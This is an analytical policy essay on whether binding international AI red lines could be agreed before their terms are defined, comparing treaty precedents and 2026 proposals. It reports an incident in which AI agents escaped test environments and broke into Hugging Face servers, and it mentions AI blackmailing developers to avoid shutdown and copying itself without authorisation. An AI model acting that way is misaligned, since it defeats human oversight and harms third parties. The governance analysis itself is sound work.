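| AI uses "incompatible" with human rights, 2024 | Duty to consider a ban | Each party; later a Conference, by recommendation | Not yet settled | None so far | Existing human rights duties and national law |
| "Scientific research" on whales, 1946 | Exception to catch limits | International Court of Justice | Majority of the judges | 68 years | Each government issued its own permits |

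The waiting times measure different things, so an average would mean little. The climate figure measures the wait for a working limit. In 1980, the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention only confirmed a test that officials could already apply. The 2026 description of an autonomous weapon is not binding.

Treaties that required consensus had both good and bad results. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention used it to extend their ban to new science, while the parties to the climate convention needed eighteen years to agree on what their open term meant. The outcomes fit somewhat better with the rule that applied until the parties agreed. Delay hurt states that wanted an exemption from the CFC ban, but it helped those that wanted one from the whaling limits.

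These patterns are suggestive, but they can't establish a cause. The sample is small and hand-picked, and the treaties differ in cost, subject, number of important states and much else, so several explanations fit the eight rows. The table also covers only negotiations that governments kept alive, so it omits talks that collapsed because nobody could agree on a definition. Including those talks might show that open terms work better or worse than the table implies.

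### Signatures, definitions and conduct

An open term can be called a success because states signed the treaty, because they later agreed on what the term meant, or because they changed what they did. States signed the test ban, and it stopped nearly all large tests without a formal definition. The talks on autonomous weapons produced a description but no treaty. The Soviet Union signed the biological convention and did not dispute its meaning, but broke it. Of these cases, only the ozone agreements clearly achieved all three results.

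Research on the three outcomes is uneven. Case studies of negotiations can show how a phrase helped secure a signature. The table mostly covers definitions. The two studies with the strongest designs, described below, measure conduct, but one covers only the design of government agencies and the other only students in a laboratory.

### How a drought tested the Israel–Jordan water treaty

Ambiguity helped Israel and Jordan sign their 1994 peace treaty. Jordan wanted Israel to recognise its water rights. Israel refused, partly because the two sides would have had to argue about how to weigh geography, past use and need, and partly because it feared further claims on the Jordan River. According to *The Role of Creative Language in Addressing Political Asymmetries* (Fischhendler, Wolf and Eckstein, 2019), the negotiators agreed in 1993 to secure each country's "rightful water share" and left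 the meaning for later. They eventually settled on "rightful allocation", which gave Jordan a reference to rights, while the treaty set the amounts.

They also disagreed about whether Jordan had any claim to the Sea of Galilee. The treaty never names the lake, although some of Jordan's water comes from it, and the negotiators deliberately left "Jordan River" ambiguous.

Fischhendler (2008), in *Ambiguity in Transboundary Environmental Dispute Resolution*, found that the two governments used deliberate ambiguity because their power was unequal, the future was uncertain and concessions touched on sovereignty. Some phrases let each government describe the treaty differently at home. Others let them change the allocation in a crisis without renegotiating. This is good evidence that the wording helped them reach agreement, though it can't show that clearer wording would have failed.

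"Rightful allocation" does not seem to have caused the later trouble, because the water annex defined it with figures. USIP's text of the *Treaty of Peace Between the State of Israel and the Hashemite Kingdom* (1994), for example, lets Israel pump 12 million cubic metres from the Yarmouk River each summer and gives Jordan the rest. The annex is much less specific about an additional 50 million cubic metres a year for Jordan, which the two countries "shall cooperate in finding". A joint committee with three members from each side had to produce a plan within a year, and the governments would then decide. The annex did not provide for disagreement or drought.

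Dombrowsky (2003), in *Water Accords in the Middle East Peace Process*, reports that Israel agreed in May 1997 to supply Jordan with 25 to 30 million cubic metres, apparently as part of the missing 50 million. The winter of 1998–99 was extremely dry. In March 1999, according to the news agency JTA, Israel's water commissioner told his Jordanian counterpart in a five-minute meeting that Israel planned to cut its supply by 40 per cent. Jordan's parliament rejected a motion to cancel the peace treaty, and the government asked the United States for help. Dombrowsky instead describes the Israeli plan as a complete stop to transfers from the lake, and says Jordan apparently threatened to end official relations before Israel gave way.

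A second study of the treaty, Fischhendler's *When Ambiguity in Treaty Design Becomes Destructive* (2008), concluded that clarifying an ambiguity becomes much riskier when politics and water supplies are unstable. The parties then treat a question about cubic metres as a question about their whole relationship. A disagreement that passes some threshold can become a conflict very quickly, so the risk does not rise steadily.

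Harvard's Program on Negotiation takes a more favorable view, crediting the treaty's survival through droughts to the joint committee and the cooperative approach behind it. It also notes that "strategic ambiguity" let the governments put off sensitive issues. Both accounts could be right, because the treaty did survive and its silence about drought did cause a crisis. But water is still mixed with wider politics. Ynet reports that Israel has linked renewing an agreement on additional water partly to the Jordanian foreign minister's criticism of Israel.

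*Design and Change in Transboundary Freshwater Agreements* (De Bruyne, Fischhendler and Haftel, 2020) found that most treaties on shared rivers and aquifers stay unchanged. Some presumably worked well enough without changes, so this is not a failure rate. The finding still suggests that anyone who leaves a term open should not count on a later amendment to define it.

### Whether states follow flexible wording

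A simple comparison of how well states comply with precise and vague provisions cannot isolate the effect of wording, because negotiators tend to weaken the provisions that would demand the most change. Linos and Pegram (2016), in *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements*, take this point about negotiators from the political scientist Barbara Koremenos. If states ignore a vague provision, the reason might be its vagueness or the difficulty of complying with it.

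Linos and Pegram avoided this problem by studying an agreement that hardly anyone negotiated. The Paris Principles of 1991 set out how a country should design a national human rights institution, an independent agency that investigates abuses and advises on laws. Fifty people from 35 countries met for three days, and few of them represented governments. A working group of four wrote the text in private, and the meeting adopted it without debate. The UN General Assembly endorsed it two years later, unchanged and without a vote. States therefore had almost no chance to soften the parts they disliked.

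The researchers recorded whether agencies in 107 countries had each of 22 safeguards. The Principles recommend eight of them in firm terms (such as a power to investigate) and nine in flexible terms (such as a power to compel evidence). They omit the other five, such as protection from dismissal without cause. Before 1991, the firmly and flexibly worded safeguards were about equally common, at 63 and 64 per cent. Experts surveyed later also rated the two groups equally hard to introduce.

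Countries that set up an agency after the meeting had an estimated 0.55 probability of including a safeguard if the Principles omitted it and 0.74 if they recommended it firmly. Flexible wording did no better than omission. The gap between omission and firm recommendation was widest in authoritarian states, where the probability rose from 0.42 to 0.81, compared with 0.60 to 0.73 in democracies.

The most troubling result is that authoritarian states that acted after 1991 included a flexibly worded safeguard with a probability of 0.44, compared with 0.64 for those that had acted earlier. Linos and Pegram suspect that the later governments adopted what critics could easily check and skimped on the rest. They treat this as tentative because it compares different countries.

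This is the best evidence here that wording affects conduct, but it should be applied to open terms with care. The researchers count options and caveats, as well as vagueness, as flexible wording, and the Principles mark most flexible recommendations with "may". A government that declines an optional safeguard has not exploited an unclear word. Experts also rated the firm safeguards somewhat more important (4.5 out of 5, against 4.0), although the Principles may have shaped their opinions by then. The study measures the design of agencies, so it does not establish that fewer people suffered abuse. It does undermine the hope that a weak provision will at least move every state a little in the right direction.

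### What a known threshold does

Laboratory experiments make it easier to study whether people cooperate better when they know where danger begins. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) had 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, play a game in groups of ten. Each player could buy ten chips at 10 cents each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought earned each member of the group 5 cents. If the group bought too few chips, a "catastrophe" cost every member €15. Players announced a group target and a personal pledge before buying, but neither was binding.

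When everyone knew that the group needed 150 chips, cooperation was fairly safe. If the other nine each bought 15, a player who bought none would save €6 on chips but lose €15. Groups with a known threshold avoided catastrophe in 18 of 20 games. Knowing the exact size of the loss made no difference.

In the other 20 games, the threshold could lie anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. Within that range, each extra chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to its buyer. Every chip also returns 5 cents, so a chip that costs €1 is worth 20 cents to the player who buys it. The same chip is worth €2 to the group, so everyone would gain if all the players kept buying, but each player does better by stopping. Catastrophe was certain in 16 of these games and at least 80 per cent likely in the other four.

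In Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, the same researchers asked how much uncertainty a group can tolerate. If the possible thresholds span a range of *W* chips, a player has reason to keep buying €1 chips, provided the others do, when:

€15 / *W* + €0.05 ≥ €1

This holds for ranges up to about 15.8 chips. The researchers tested five versions on another 500 students, with ten groups per version. When the threshold was exactly 150, eight groups avoided catastrophe. When it lay between 145 and 155, four groups avoided it for certain and the other six had at least a 30 per cent chance of doing so. When it lay between 140 and 160, no group avoided it. Slightly better information about the threshold can therefore greatly change the outcome, but only near the dividing line.

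The experiments do not really support the view that the climate parties should have defined "dangerous" sooner. A Conference of the Parties can agree on a number, but that does not reveal where catastrophe begins. The players could also set themselves a target. When only the threshold was uncertain, they proposed about 166 chips on average and bought about 77. On this evidence, the 2°C limit would not by itself have cut emissions much. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend changing the incentives instead, for example with trade restrictions like those in the Montreal Protocol.

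The experiments provide evidence about conduct, and only indirectly about treaty wording. They vary what players know about nature, while an open term leaves states unsure of what they have promised one another. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, a related working paper, is a little more relevant because it found that uncertainty did the most harm when players did not know even the probabilities of the possible thresholds. Even so, students who play once for a few euros are very different from governments that meet every year and can punish or reward each other.

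### When delegation has tended to work

Leaving a term for a later body to define has gone better under five conditions, each given here with the strongest counterexample.

- The parties give a particular body the task and a date. The 1985 ozone resolution aimed for a protocol in 1987, and governments met the date. The 1995 interim agreement between Israel and the Palestinians also postponed a question, by recognising Palestinian water rights in the West Bank and leaving their content to final-status talks. Dombrowsky reports that those talks were due to finish by September 2000 and that the two sides had hardly discussed water by then.
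- The body can decide over an objection. The ozone parties can vote if consensus fails. But the biological weapons conferences extended their ban without that option. Hardly any government openly wanted that ban to be narrower, so a vote may matter only when some states want the term to stay open.
- The stricter rule applies until the parties agree otherwise. This worked for the CFC ban but less well for methyl bromide, where influential applicants got larger exemptions than the experts advised.
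- Outsiders can check what falls under the definition. A laboratory can identify a CFC. Physicists can also state exactly when a chain reaction begins to grow, yet governments never wrote that line into the test ban.
- The states that the definition would restrict most can do without what it forbids. The prospect of substitutes helped with CFCs, and few armies needed blinding lasers. The nuclear powers are the awkward exception, since the United States accepted zero yield although the Pentagon had wanted an exception.

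The treatment of CFCs meets all five conditions, so it cannot show which of them mattered. The last is probably the most important but also the easiest to abuse, because an observer can always conclude afterwards that a state accepted a definition because it found it tolerable. A fair test would record each government's interests beforehand, for example from production figures or weapons in service. The expert group on autonomous weapons offers such a test. It has a task and a date, 2028, but it needs consensus, states may keep building the weapons in the meantime, and several military powers want them. A binding protocol that included those powers would count against three of the five conditions.

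## Whether AI red lines could be agreed before they are defined

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urges governments to agree on "clear and verifiable" red lines and have them in operation, "with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. These demands rule out signing an agreement first and defining the red lines later. More than 300 prominent people signed the call, including Nobel laureates, former heads of state and senior researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

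The September 2025 call leaves the red lines undefined. Its organisers, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, list examples on their website but endorse none of them, and leave the definitions to "scientific-diplomatic dialogues". One critic objected that the central question was what the lines are. CeSIA's director, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, replied that the call is "intentionally broad" and that the exact wording must come from a negotiation. The campaigners therefore gathered support for precise rules with a text that does not specify them. This is some evidence that broad wording attracts signatures, though signing an open letter creates no legal duty.

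The organisers' timetable was also more modest than the call. They hoped that by the end of 2026 the UN General Assembly would invite negotiations or a group of willing ministers would launch them. In late November there was still no international agreement on AI red lines. The nearest thing to one is a 2024 understanding between the American and Chinese presidents that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. It is a political statement, and neither government can verify that the other is honouring it.

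### The proposals of autumn 2026

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, came closest to what the campaign wants. On 7 September he asked the countries that host AI development, or belong to its supply chains, to agree on things AI should never be allowed to do. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes his view that AI is "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers to avoid being turned off. He also called for independent verification and common safety limits, according to *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (Arete News, 2026). "Too powerful" is as vague as "dangerous", but an investigator could establish whether a system had escaped or blackmailed its developers. In July, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and reached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

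Two weeks after Türk's speech, the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway published a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" (the most advanced models). They asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). They did not specify the thresholds, and Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that governments would have to negotiate them later. By 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

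President Emmanuel Macron of France gathered a different group on 9 November. They signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). It commits governments and companies to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with common technical standards, but sets no limit that a model must not cross. The Dutch government lists the leaders of nine countries and nine companies as signatories.

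At an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a "principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management" within a year, with independent oversight (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries need common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

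Amandeep Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, told reporters before the summit that Guterres's "framework" is something countries can use to build their own safety systems, not a treaty or regulation. It is therefore not a framework convention. The summit's joint call is weaker still, since it only asks states to "begin discussions", as dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so a successor will have to pursue it.

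### The argument for signing first

A government that wanted binding red lines quickly could still argue for the approach that states took to the climate. The argument has four premises:

1. States share the aim of a red line and disagree only about its definition.
2. Open wording lets them all consent.
3. A later body can define the terms in time.
4. The open duty does useful work until then.

The last two can partly substitute for each other. The duty would matter little in the meantime if a body defined every term within six months, and the body could take its time if the duty worked well without definitions. Nothing can substitute for the first two in this way, because a later body needs a treaty to interpret.

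### Whether states share the aim

According to Global Issues, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI during the General Assembly's high-level week in September, compared with three in 2017. The organisers of the Global Call say the same six topics came up at each of their workshops: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, offensive hacking, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and the safety of children.

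The workshops are weaker evidence than they sound, because the campaign convened them and the governments it names as participants do not include the United States, China or Russia. Governments can also agree on a topic without sharing an aim. For example, every government worries about hackers, but several also employ many of them.

A government may also argue about definitions because it does not want to be bound. The talks on autonomous weapons support this explanation, since delegations agreed on a description in September and some of them refused to negotiate a treaty in November. A better definition of "AI" or "control" would not resolve the objection of President Donald Trump, who told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

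But a government that rejects global control in general may accept a specific prohibition. The United States had reached the nuclear understanding with China, and in September the two countries discussed a system for alerting each other to AI safety problems, according to an Associated Press report in Boston 25 News.

Whether states share an aim probably depends on the kind of red line. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, distinguishes between unacceptable uses, which are things people do with AI, and unacceptable behaviours, which a system must never engage in even if someone instructs it to. Many governments benefit from uses such as surveillance and targeting, but it is hard to think of one that would benefit from behaviour such as a model copying itself onto strangers' servers and obeying nobody. States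 are therefore more likely to share the aim of preventing loss of control than that of restraining their own security services.

A government may sincerely want to prevent loss of control and still be unwilling to let its companies fall behind. A company that must prove its model can't escape will release it later than one that doesn't have to. The Brussels Times reports that the AI industry is divided, with some leading figures urging a slowdown and the heads of Nvidia and Meta wanting to press ahead.

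Negotiators can test whether a reluctant government objects only to the wording by inviting it to write the definition itself, as narrowly as it likes, and seeing whether it will then accept a binding rule. The United States accepted the ban on blinding lasers once the wording protected its range-finders. If a government rejects a binding rule even with its own definition, more work on the wording is unlikely to help.

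### What consent to open wording is worth

Open wording has often helped governments to sign, but the texts of autumn 2026 suggest that it isn't enough. They were open and non-binding, so they should have been very easy to accept, but neither the United States nor China was among the first signatories of the Finnish and Norwegian call. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris declaration either, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

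The Paris text shows what careful wording can achieve among parties willing to sign. Developers promise mechanisms to shut down model operations "within their control". Some signatories, such as Mistral AI, publish models that anyone can download, and a developer can't switch off a copy running on somebody else's computer. A promise to be able to stop every copy would have ruled out publishing models in this way. The phrase "within their control" meant that Mistral and OpenAI could sign the same sentence, but it also leaves out the copies that are hardest to stop.

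CeSIA, which helps to run the Global Call, complained that the declaration is too weak. Linos and Pegram found that flexible recommendations worked no better than making none, which gives this complaint some support from outside AI. A vague promise may therefore do nothing except give the public the impression that governments have dealt with the problem.

Defenders of open wording can reply, following Richard Bilder, that governments should sign now, while they are still unsure who would gain or lose from a strict rule.

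It may already be too late for an AI agreement to rely on states' uncertainty about who will be ahead. Guterres warned at Bridgetown that two countries and a limited number of companies hold most of the capacity to turn AI into a weapon. The leading governments know they are ahead, and Canfil argues that a state that expects to be ahead has a reason to keep terms narrow. Smaller states know they are behind, so they have a reason to want broad terms.

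The value of a government's consent to an undefined term also depends on what else it accepts. A government that keeps a veto over every later definition has given up very little. Its signature is worth a good deal, even on the first day, if it agrees to accept a definition it may have voted against, as parties to the Montreal Protocol did for faster cuts. But a government that dislikes the prohibition will also see that this commits it to more. Open wording makes a treaty easier to sign largely because each government expects to keep some say over what it means, and a strong procedure for defining the terms takes away some of that say.

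### Whether a later body could keep up

States took two and a half years to get from the ozone convention to a list of chemicals, which was quick for a framework convention. AI systems change a great deal in that time.

The most widely used measure of their progress is the "time horizon" developed by METR, an American organisation that tests AI models. It is the length of task that a model completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version that requires an 80 per cent success rate.

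If the doubling time is four months, the horizon grows eightfold in a year and about 180-fold in two and a half years. Suppose a treaty body sets a threshold at tasks that take a person 160 hours, or about a month of work, when the best models can manage 16-hour tasks. Models would cross the threshold after about thirteen months, quite possibly before the parties had finished writing the rule into national law.

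These figures have serious limits. METR's tasks come mostly from software and related technical work, so they are a poor guide to how well a model could manipulate voters or help make a pathogen. A model that succeeds half the time is also far from reliable. By spring 2026 the strongest model had reached at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above that length unreliable with its current tasks, so this measure cannot confirm that the pace has continued. No treaty should be planned around a 180-fold increase, but the argument depends only on the horizon having recently doubled several times within the period that treaty bodies usually need for one decision.

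How much this matters depends on the kind of term the body has to define. A capability threshold, the kind of term the Finnish and Norwegian call relies on, goes out of date quickly because capabilities keep changing. A description of conduct, such as "copying itself to another computer without permission", lasts longer because it means much the same whether the system can work alone for an hour or a month. Similarly, the Biological Weapons Convention's purpose test still applied to organisms that nobody could make in 1972. The parties would still have to decide new cases, such as whether a future system has permission if it persuades a junior employee to copy it.

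But a prohibition on AI behaviour has to do more than describe the behaviour, because punishing a company after its system has escaped may be no use. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which scientists from China and Western countries issued in Beijing in 2024, puts the burden on developers to demonstrate beforehand that their systems will not cross a line. Developers do this with tests, which go out of date as models change. The scientists therefore recommended automating much of the evaluation, with human oversight. A treaty could keep the same description of forbidden conduct for decades and still need new tests every few months.

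A conference of governments that moves slowly could leave the tests to experts, as the ozone parties rely on technical panels. The UN's independent scientific panel on AI predates this year's talks and released a thematic brief in September. But in June the panel warned that AI is "outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt", according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026). An AI expert may not be able to tell a treaty body which test would reveal a dangerous model, whereas a chemist advising the ozone parties could at least identify CFC-11.

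Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, objects in the Swiss news report *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* (cash.ch) that a worldwide agreement takes years to negotiate while companies carry on undisturbed. He would rather have the European Union and the United States enforce the laws they already have, including those against hacking, and threaten executives with prison or their companies with fines in the billions. His objection is a good reason not to wait for a treaty but a weaker reason not to negotiate one, because governments can do both, and an EU fine does not deter a laboratory that has no business in Europe.

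### What an undefined prohibition would do in the meantime

The parties to the climate convention could wait for a definition because they had other duties to carry out, but a company under an undefined prohibition has to decide whether to release a model without waiting for the definition.

The Global Call's organisers ask for clarity, but their own examples of possible red lines contain open terms. The right-hand column lists cases on which sensible lawyers could disagree.

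| Possible red line | Open words | A difficult case |
|---|---|---|
| AI must not control nuclear weapons | "critical command-and-control decisions" | Software chooses which radar warnings reach the duty officer |
| No killing without a human in charge | "meaningful human control" | A commander sets the area and the hour, and the weapon finds the targets |
| No self-replication | "explicit human authorization" | An AI agent has standing permission to start copies of itself on rented servers |
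| No system that people can't stop | "immediately terminated" | Thousands of people have already downloaded the model |
| No help with weapons of mass destruction | "facilitate" | A chatbot explains to a student how anthrax spores survive heat |

The last case resembles a problem raised in *AI red lines*, a World Economic Forum article by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight colleagues. They point out that advice on such weapons is hard to define because what counts as effective advice depends on the user's intentions and existing knowledge. The same paragraph on spores might be useless to a microbiologist, harmless to a student and enough to fill a gap in a would-be poisoner's knowledge. More time would not solve this. A drafter would have to choose between a broad rule that blocks some legitimate teaching and a narrow one that allows some dangerous help.

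An undefined prohibition could put cautious companies at a disadvantage. One company might stop its agents from starting copies of themselves and lose customers to a rival whose lawyers decided that standing permission was explicit enough. Most legal systems don't let courts punish people under a rule too vague to follow, so each parliament would have to write its own definition. That could reduce the uncertainty within each country, but the rules could still differ between countries. The organisers want a treaty partly to stop companies from moving to the country with the loosest rules, and those differences could still give companies a reason to move.

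Governments have the same incentive as the rival company, and usually no court above them. A state accused of letting a dangerous system run could say that an official had authorised it or that the system was never really out of control. Some of these excuses would fail under a good-faith reading of the treaty. But a government can hold to a bad reading for a long time when no tribunal has jurisdiction, and it may also be the only one with access to the records.

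The best reply to these objections is that a vague prohibition still has clear cases. A model that copies itself to outside servers after its developers have forbidden it to has clearly replicated without authorisation, even if no treaty defines the term. Governments agreed that emissions were too high long before they agreed on what "dangerous" meant, and they could likewise condemn a clear case of unauthorised replication before agreeing on a definition. A vague prohibition could also discourage governments from openly defending the worst conduct, as the ban on biological weapons did.

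The nuclear understanding illustrates both points. It clearly excludes a system that launches missiles by itself, which may be the most important case, but it is much less clear about software that supplies the humans with information. Robin Geiss, who heads UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, told reporters in October that AI is spreading into early warning, intelligence gathering and reconnaissance, and that it is hard to say when people lose control. For example, an officer with four minutes to assess a machine's warning may be making the decision only formally.

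An AI prohibition with undefined terms would have some effect. The effect would be strongest where the conduct is blatant and visible to outsiders, and weakest where a company or ministry holds all the evidence. Many of the behaviours that worry campaigners would happen inside a laboratory before anyone else knew about them.

### Defining the terms first

Russell and his colleagues think that a good red line should be clear, obviously unacceptable to cross, and the same everywhere. The article on the OECD's site is stricter about clarity and argues that a line has to be precise enough to test whether a system will cross it. It sets out a practical way to reach that precision, in which experts first describe conduct that is definitely acceptable and conduct that is definitely not, then work through cases to shrink the grey area between them until what remains hardly matters.

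This method suits self-replication much better than "power-seeking", because copying is an identifiable event. The article suggests defining power-seeking as an action that gives the system a substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future. But an agent that installs a faster database at its user's request, or earns its user some money, has probably done that. The article also suggests a list of special cases, which might well be better but would take time to write.

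Several organisations are already working on common terms and measures. At Bridgetown, Guterres recommended comparable assessments and "common terminology", according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). The Paris signatories want to align how they classify incidents. UNIDIR opened a forum on military AI in October and is drafting voluntary guidelines for industry. All five recognised nuclear powers have given money to its new AI centre. UNIDIR also plans a lexicon of AI security terms, which would help establish common terms.

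A lexicon could show negotiators early on, rather than years into the talks, that engineers and diplomats mean different things by "autonomous". It could also show which disagreements are only about vocabulary, before anyone has a treaty to defend. But governments would still have to choose among the meanings it recorded. For example, "control" can mean approving each action or being able to intervene, and governments would argue over which of the two a red line requires for the same reasons as before.

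If definitions must come first, a reluctant government can also delay an agreement by delaying the definitions. Negotiators spent years on wording in the talks on autonomous weapons and on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention, and neither set of talks produced a treaty. The laser protocol is the encouraging example of defining first, but a precise definition helps most when the forbidden conduct is narrow and few governments want to engage in it.

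### Agreeing on non-binding lines first

Governments could instead move faster by agreeing on red lines that have no legal force, then making them binding after seeing how the terms work in practice. Two weeks after the Paris text launched with about nine governments, Macron told the Bridgetown summit that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it, according to dpa-AFX. Non-binding texts can also include companies, which can't join a treaty but run the systems and know the most about them.

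Earlier examples are less impressive. In 2021 all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation against using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. The Global Call's organisers count it as an existing red line, but governments with very large networks of cameras and face-recognition software kept those networks after accepting the recommendation. At the Seoul summit in 2024, leading AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately reduced. Each company chose its own thresholds, and the Global Call's organisers concede that someone would have to harmonise and strengthen them.

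As in the talks on autonomous weapons, agreement on a non-binding text is weak evidence of what governments would accept as law. A term that everyone accepts in a declaration may become controversial once misreading it could mean breaking the law.

Macron told the summit in a video message that companies should have to agree to the Paris declaration's principles to sell in a market, which could give the declaration more force without a treaty. This resembles the Montreal Protocol's restrictions on trade with non-members, and it could reach companies whose governments refuse to sign anything. But customs officers enforcing the protocol could check a shipment against a list of chemicals, while a regulator enforcing the Paris principles would have to decide whether a company's shutdown mechanism was good enough, and the declaration does not define what counts as good enough.

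## A worked example: a cyberattack red line with a delegated definition

A binding AI red line would need a prohibition, a body that can define its open terms, and an interim rule, all in a text that governments would sign. Two published proposals for an AI framework convention supply some of these parts, and the EU's AI Act supplies another. A prohibition on runaway hacking agents is a good test of how well these parts fit together, because in July 2026 one company's agents did roughly what the prohibition is meant to prevent.

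### Two designs for an AI framework convention

Villalobos and Maas think a framework convention might be the only workable route to a global agreement. Without one, the United States and its allies could sign a treaty on model safety that protects their lead, while China leads developing countries into another that emphasises sharing AI's benefits. A broad convention could include both groups by starting with vague duties that each can accept. It would also avoid fixing detailed rules too early, which is risky because multilateral treaties are very hard to amend.

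They also warn that some governments will treat a vague duty as the most they need to do. Protocols are slow. Kyoto took effect eleven years after the climate convention did, and the Paris Agreement twenty-two years after. States can also ratify the convention and then refuse to join the protocols that would burden them. Worst of all, they say, a weak convention might create "the illusion of comprehensive international regulation" and crowd out better solutions.

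The hybrid they recommend would set firm rules where states already agree and list protocols that the parties must negotiate, perhaps by set dates. It would also let the COP develop basic verification without a new protocol, and could make market access depend on compliance.

The difficulty is deciding where states already agree. As an example of a firm rule, Villalobos and Maas suggest banning "highly advanced" systems that could plan over longer periods, might be misaligned, or could "very easily and widely be misused". Those terms are about as vague as "dangerous", and ordinary commercial products can now arguably plan over longer periods.

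Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a paper for a Canadian think tank, prefer a short convention followed quickly by a protocol on safety. Under the protocol, no state could allow the development or use of AI that poses "an unacceptable risk to global public safety". They give this very open term a structure of four levels:

- AI with negligible global risk needs no common rules.
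- If the risk is manageable, developers and users need a licence that meets common standards.
- If it is higher but tolerable, only a joint international laboratory may build and run the system.
- If it is unacceptable, nobody may build the system until better safeguards exist.

A political council would decide how much risk belongs in each level, and a scientific commission would rate particular kinds of system and revise the ratings as the systems change. The IPCC insisted on the same division of labour over "dangerous" climate change. Under the proposal's sensible interim rule, regulators would use the most cautious estimates within a reasonable range while scientists disagree about a system, so a developer would gain nothing by prolonging the disagreement.

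Cass-Beggs and colleagues point to nuclear power, where regulators typically require the chance of severe core damage to stay below one in 10,000 a year. But they concede that methods for estimating such risks from AI are still at an early stage. They also don't specify how the council would vote, which could matter more than any other part of the design. If the council needed consensus to declare a risk unacceptable, it could never do so when the country whose company had built the system objected.

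### The EU's adjustable threshold

The EU's AI Act of 2024 includes a working procedure for updating a technical threshold. The Act puts extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). Legislators knew this figure would go out of date, so they gave the European Commission the power to change it.

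The Commission adopts a "delegated act" setting a new figure. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, and either can extend this period by another three. A majority of all members of the Parliament or a qualified majority of governments can block the change, so no single country has a veto. The Parliament or the governments can also revoke the Commission's power to make such changes. The EU's founding treaty limits such delegation to the non-essential parts of a law, so the Commission could not use it to rewrite the Act's purpose.

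A treaty could copy this arrangement by fixing the prohibition and letting a smaller body update the measurements. It would be harder to operate than the EU's version, because the EU already has a commission, a parliament and a court that its members must obey, and it chose to measure training compute, which is easy to count. Two models trained with the same amount of compute can differ greatly in their ability to break into a hospital's network.

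### The prohibition and the incident

The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* give as one example a ban on "the uncontrolled release of cyberoffensive agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure". Cyberoffensive agents are AI systems that can attack computers without step-by-step instructions. IDAIS would instead forbid systems from autonomously carrying out cyberattacks that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". A 2025 World Economic Forum article by Stuart Russell and his colleagues simply mentions "breaking into computer systems", whether or not a system is released, damage is done or the target is critical.

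In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks, with their usual safeguards reduced. Agents running on these models escaped their isolated test environments and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the breach mainly to an internal research model that the company did not intend to release. Without any human directing them to, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

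Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on the 19th, and the company connected the two events on the 20th and announced its involvement the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed, or failed to act on, several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

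The three drafts below are illustrations written to compare ways of handling the open terms. No government or organisation has proposed them.

### A bare ban

> No party shall permit the uncontrolled release of AI agents that disrupt critical infrastructure.

OpenAI could deny that there was a "release", since companies release a model when they publish or sell it, and this one was for internal use. A lawyer might add that the agents only sent commands to outside computers, while the model stayed where it was. The other side would answer that a release can be accidental, as when a factory releases a gas. The word is ambiguous in the strict sense because it has two ordinary meanings, which give opposite results here.

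"Uncontrolled" fits better, since OpenAI wrote of dangerous actions "that no human directed". But the company stopped the evaluation once it understood what was happening, and it could argue that it had the means to do so all along. That raises the same question as the talks on autonomous weapons, whether control means directing a system or being able to intervene.

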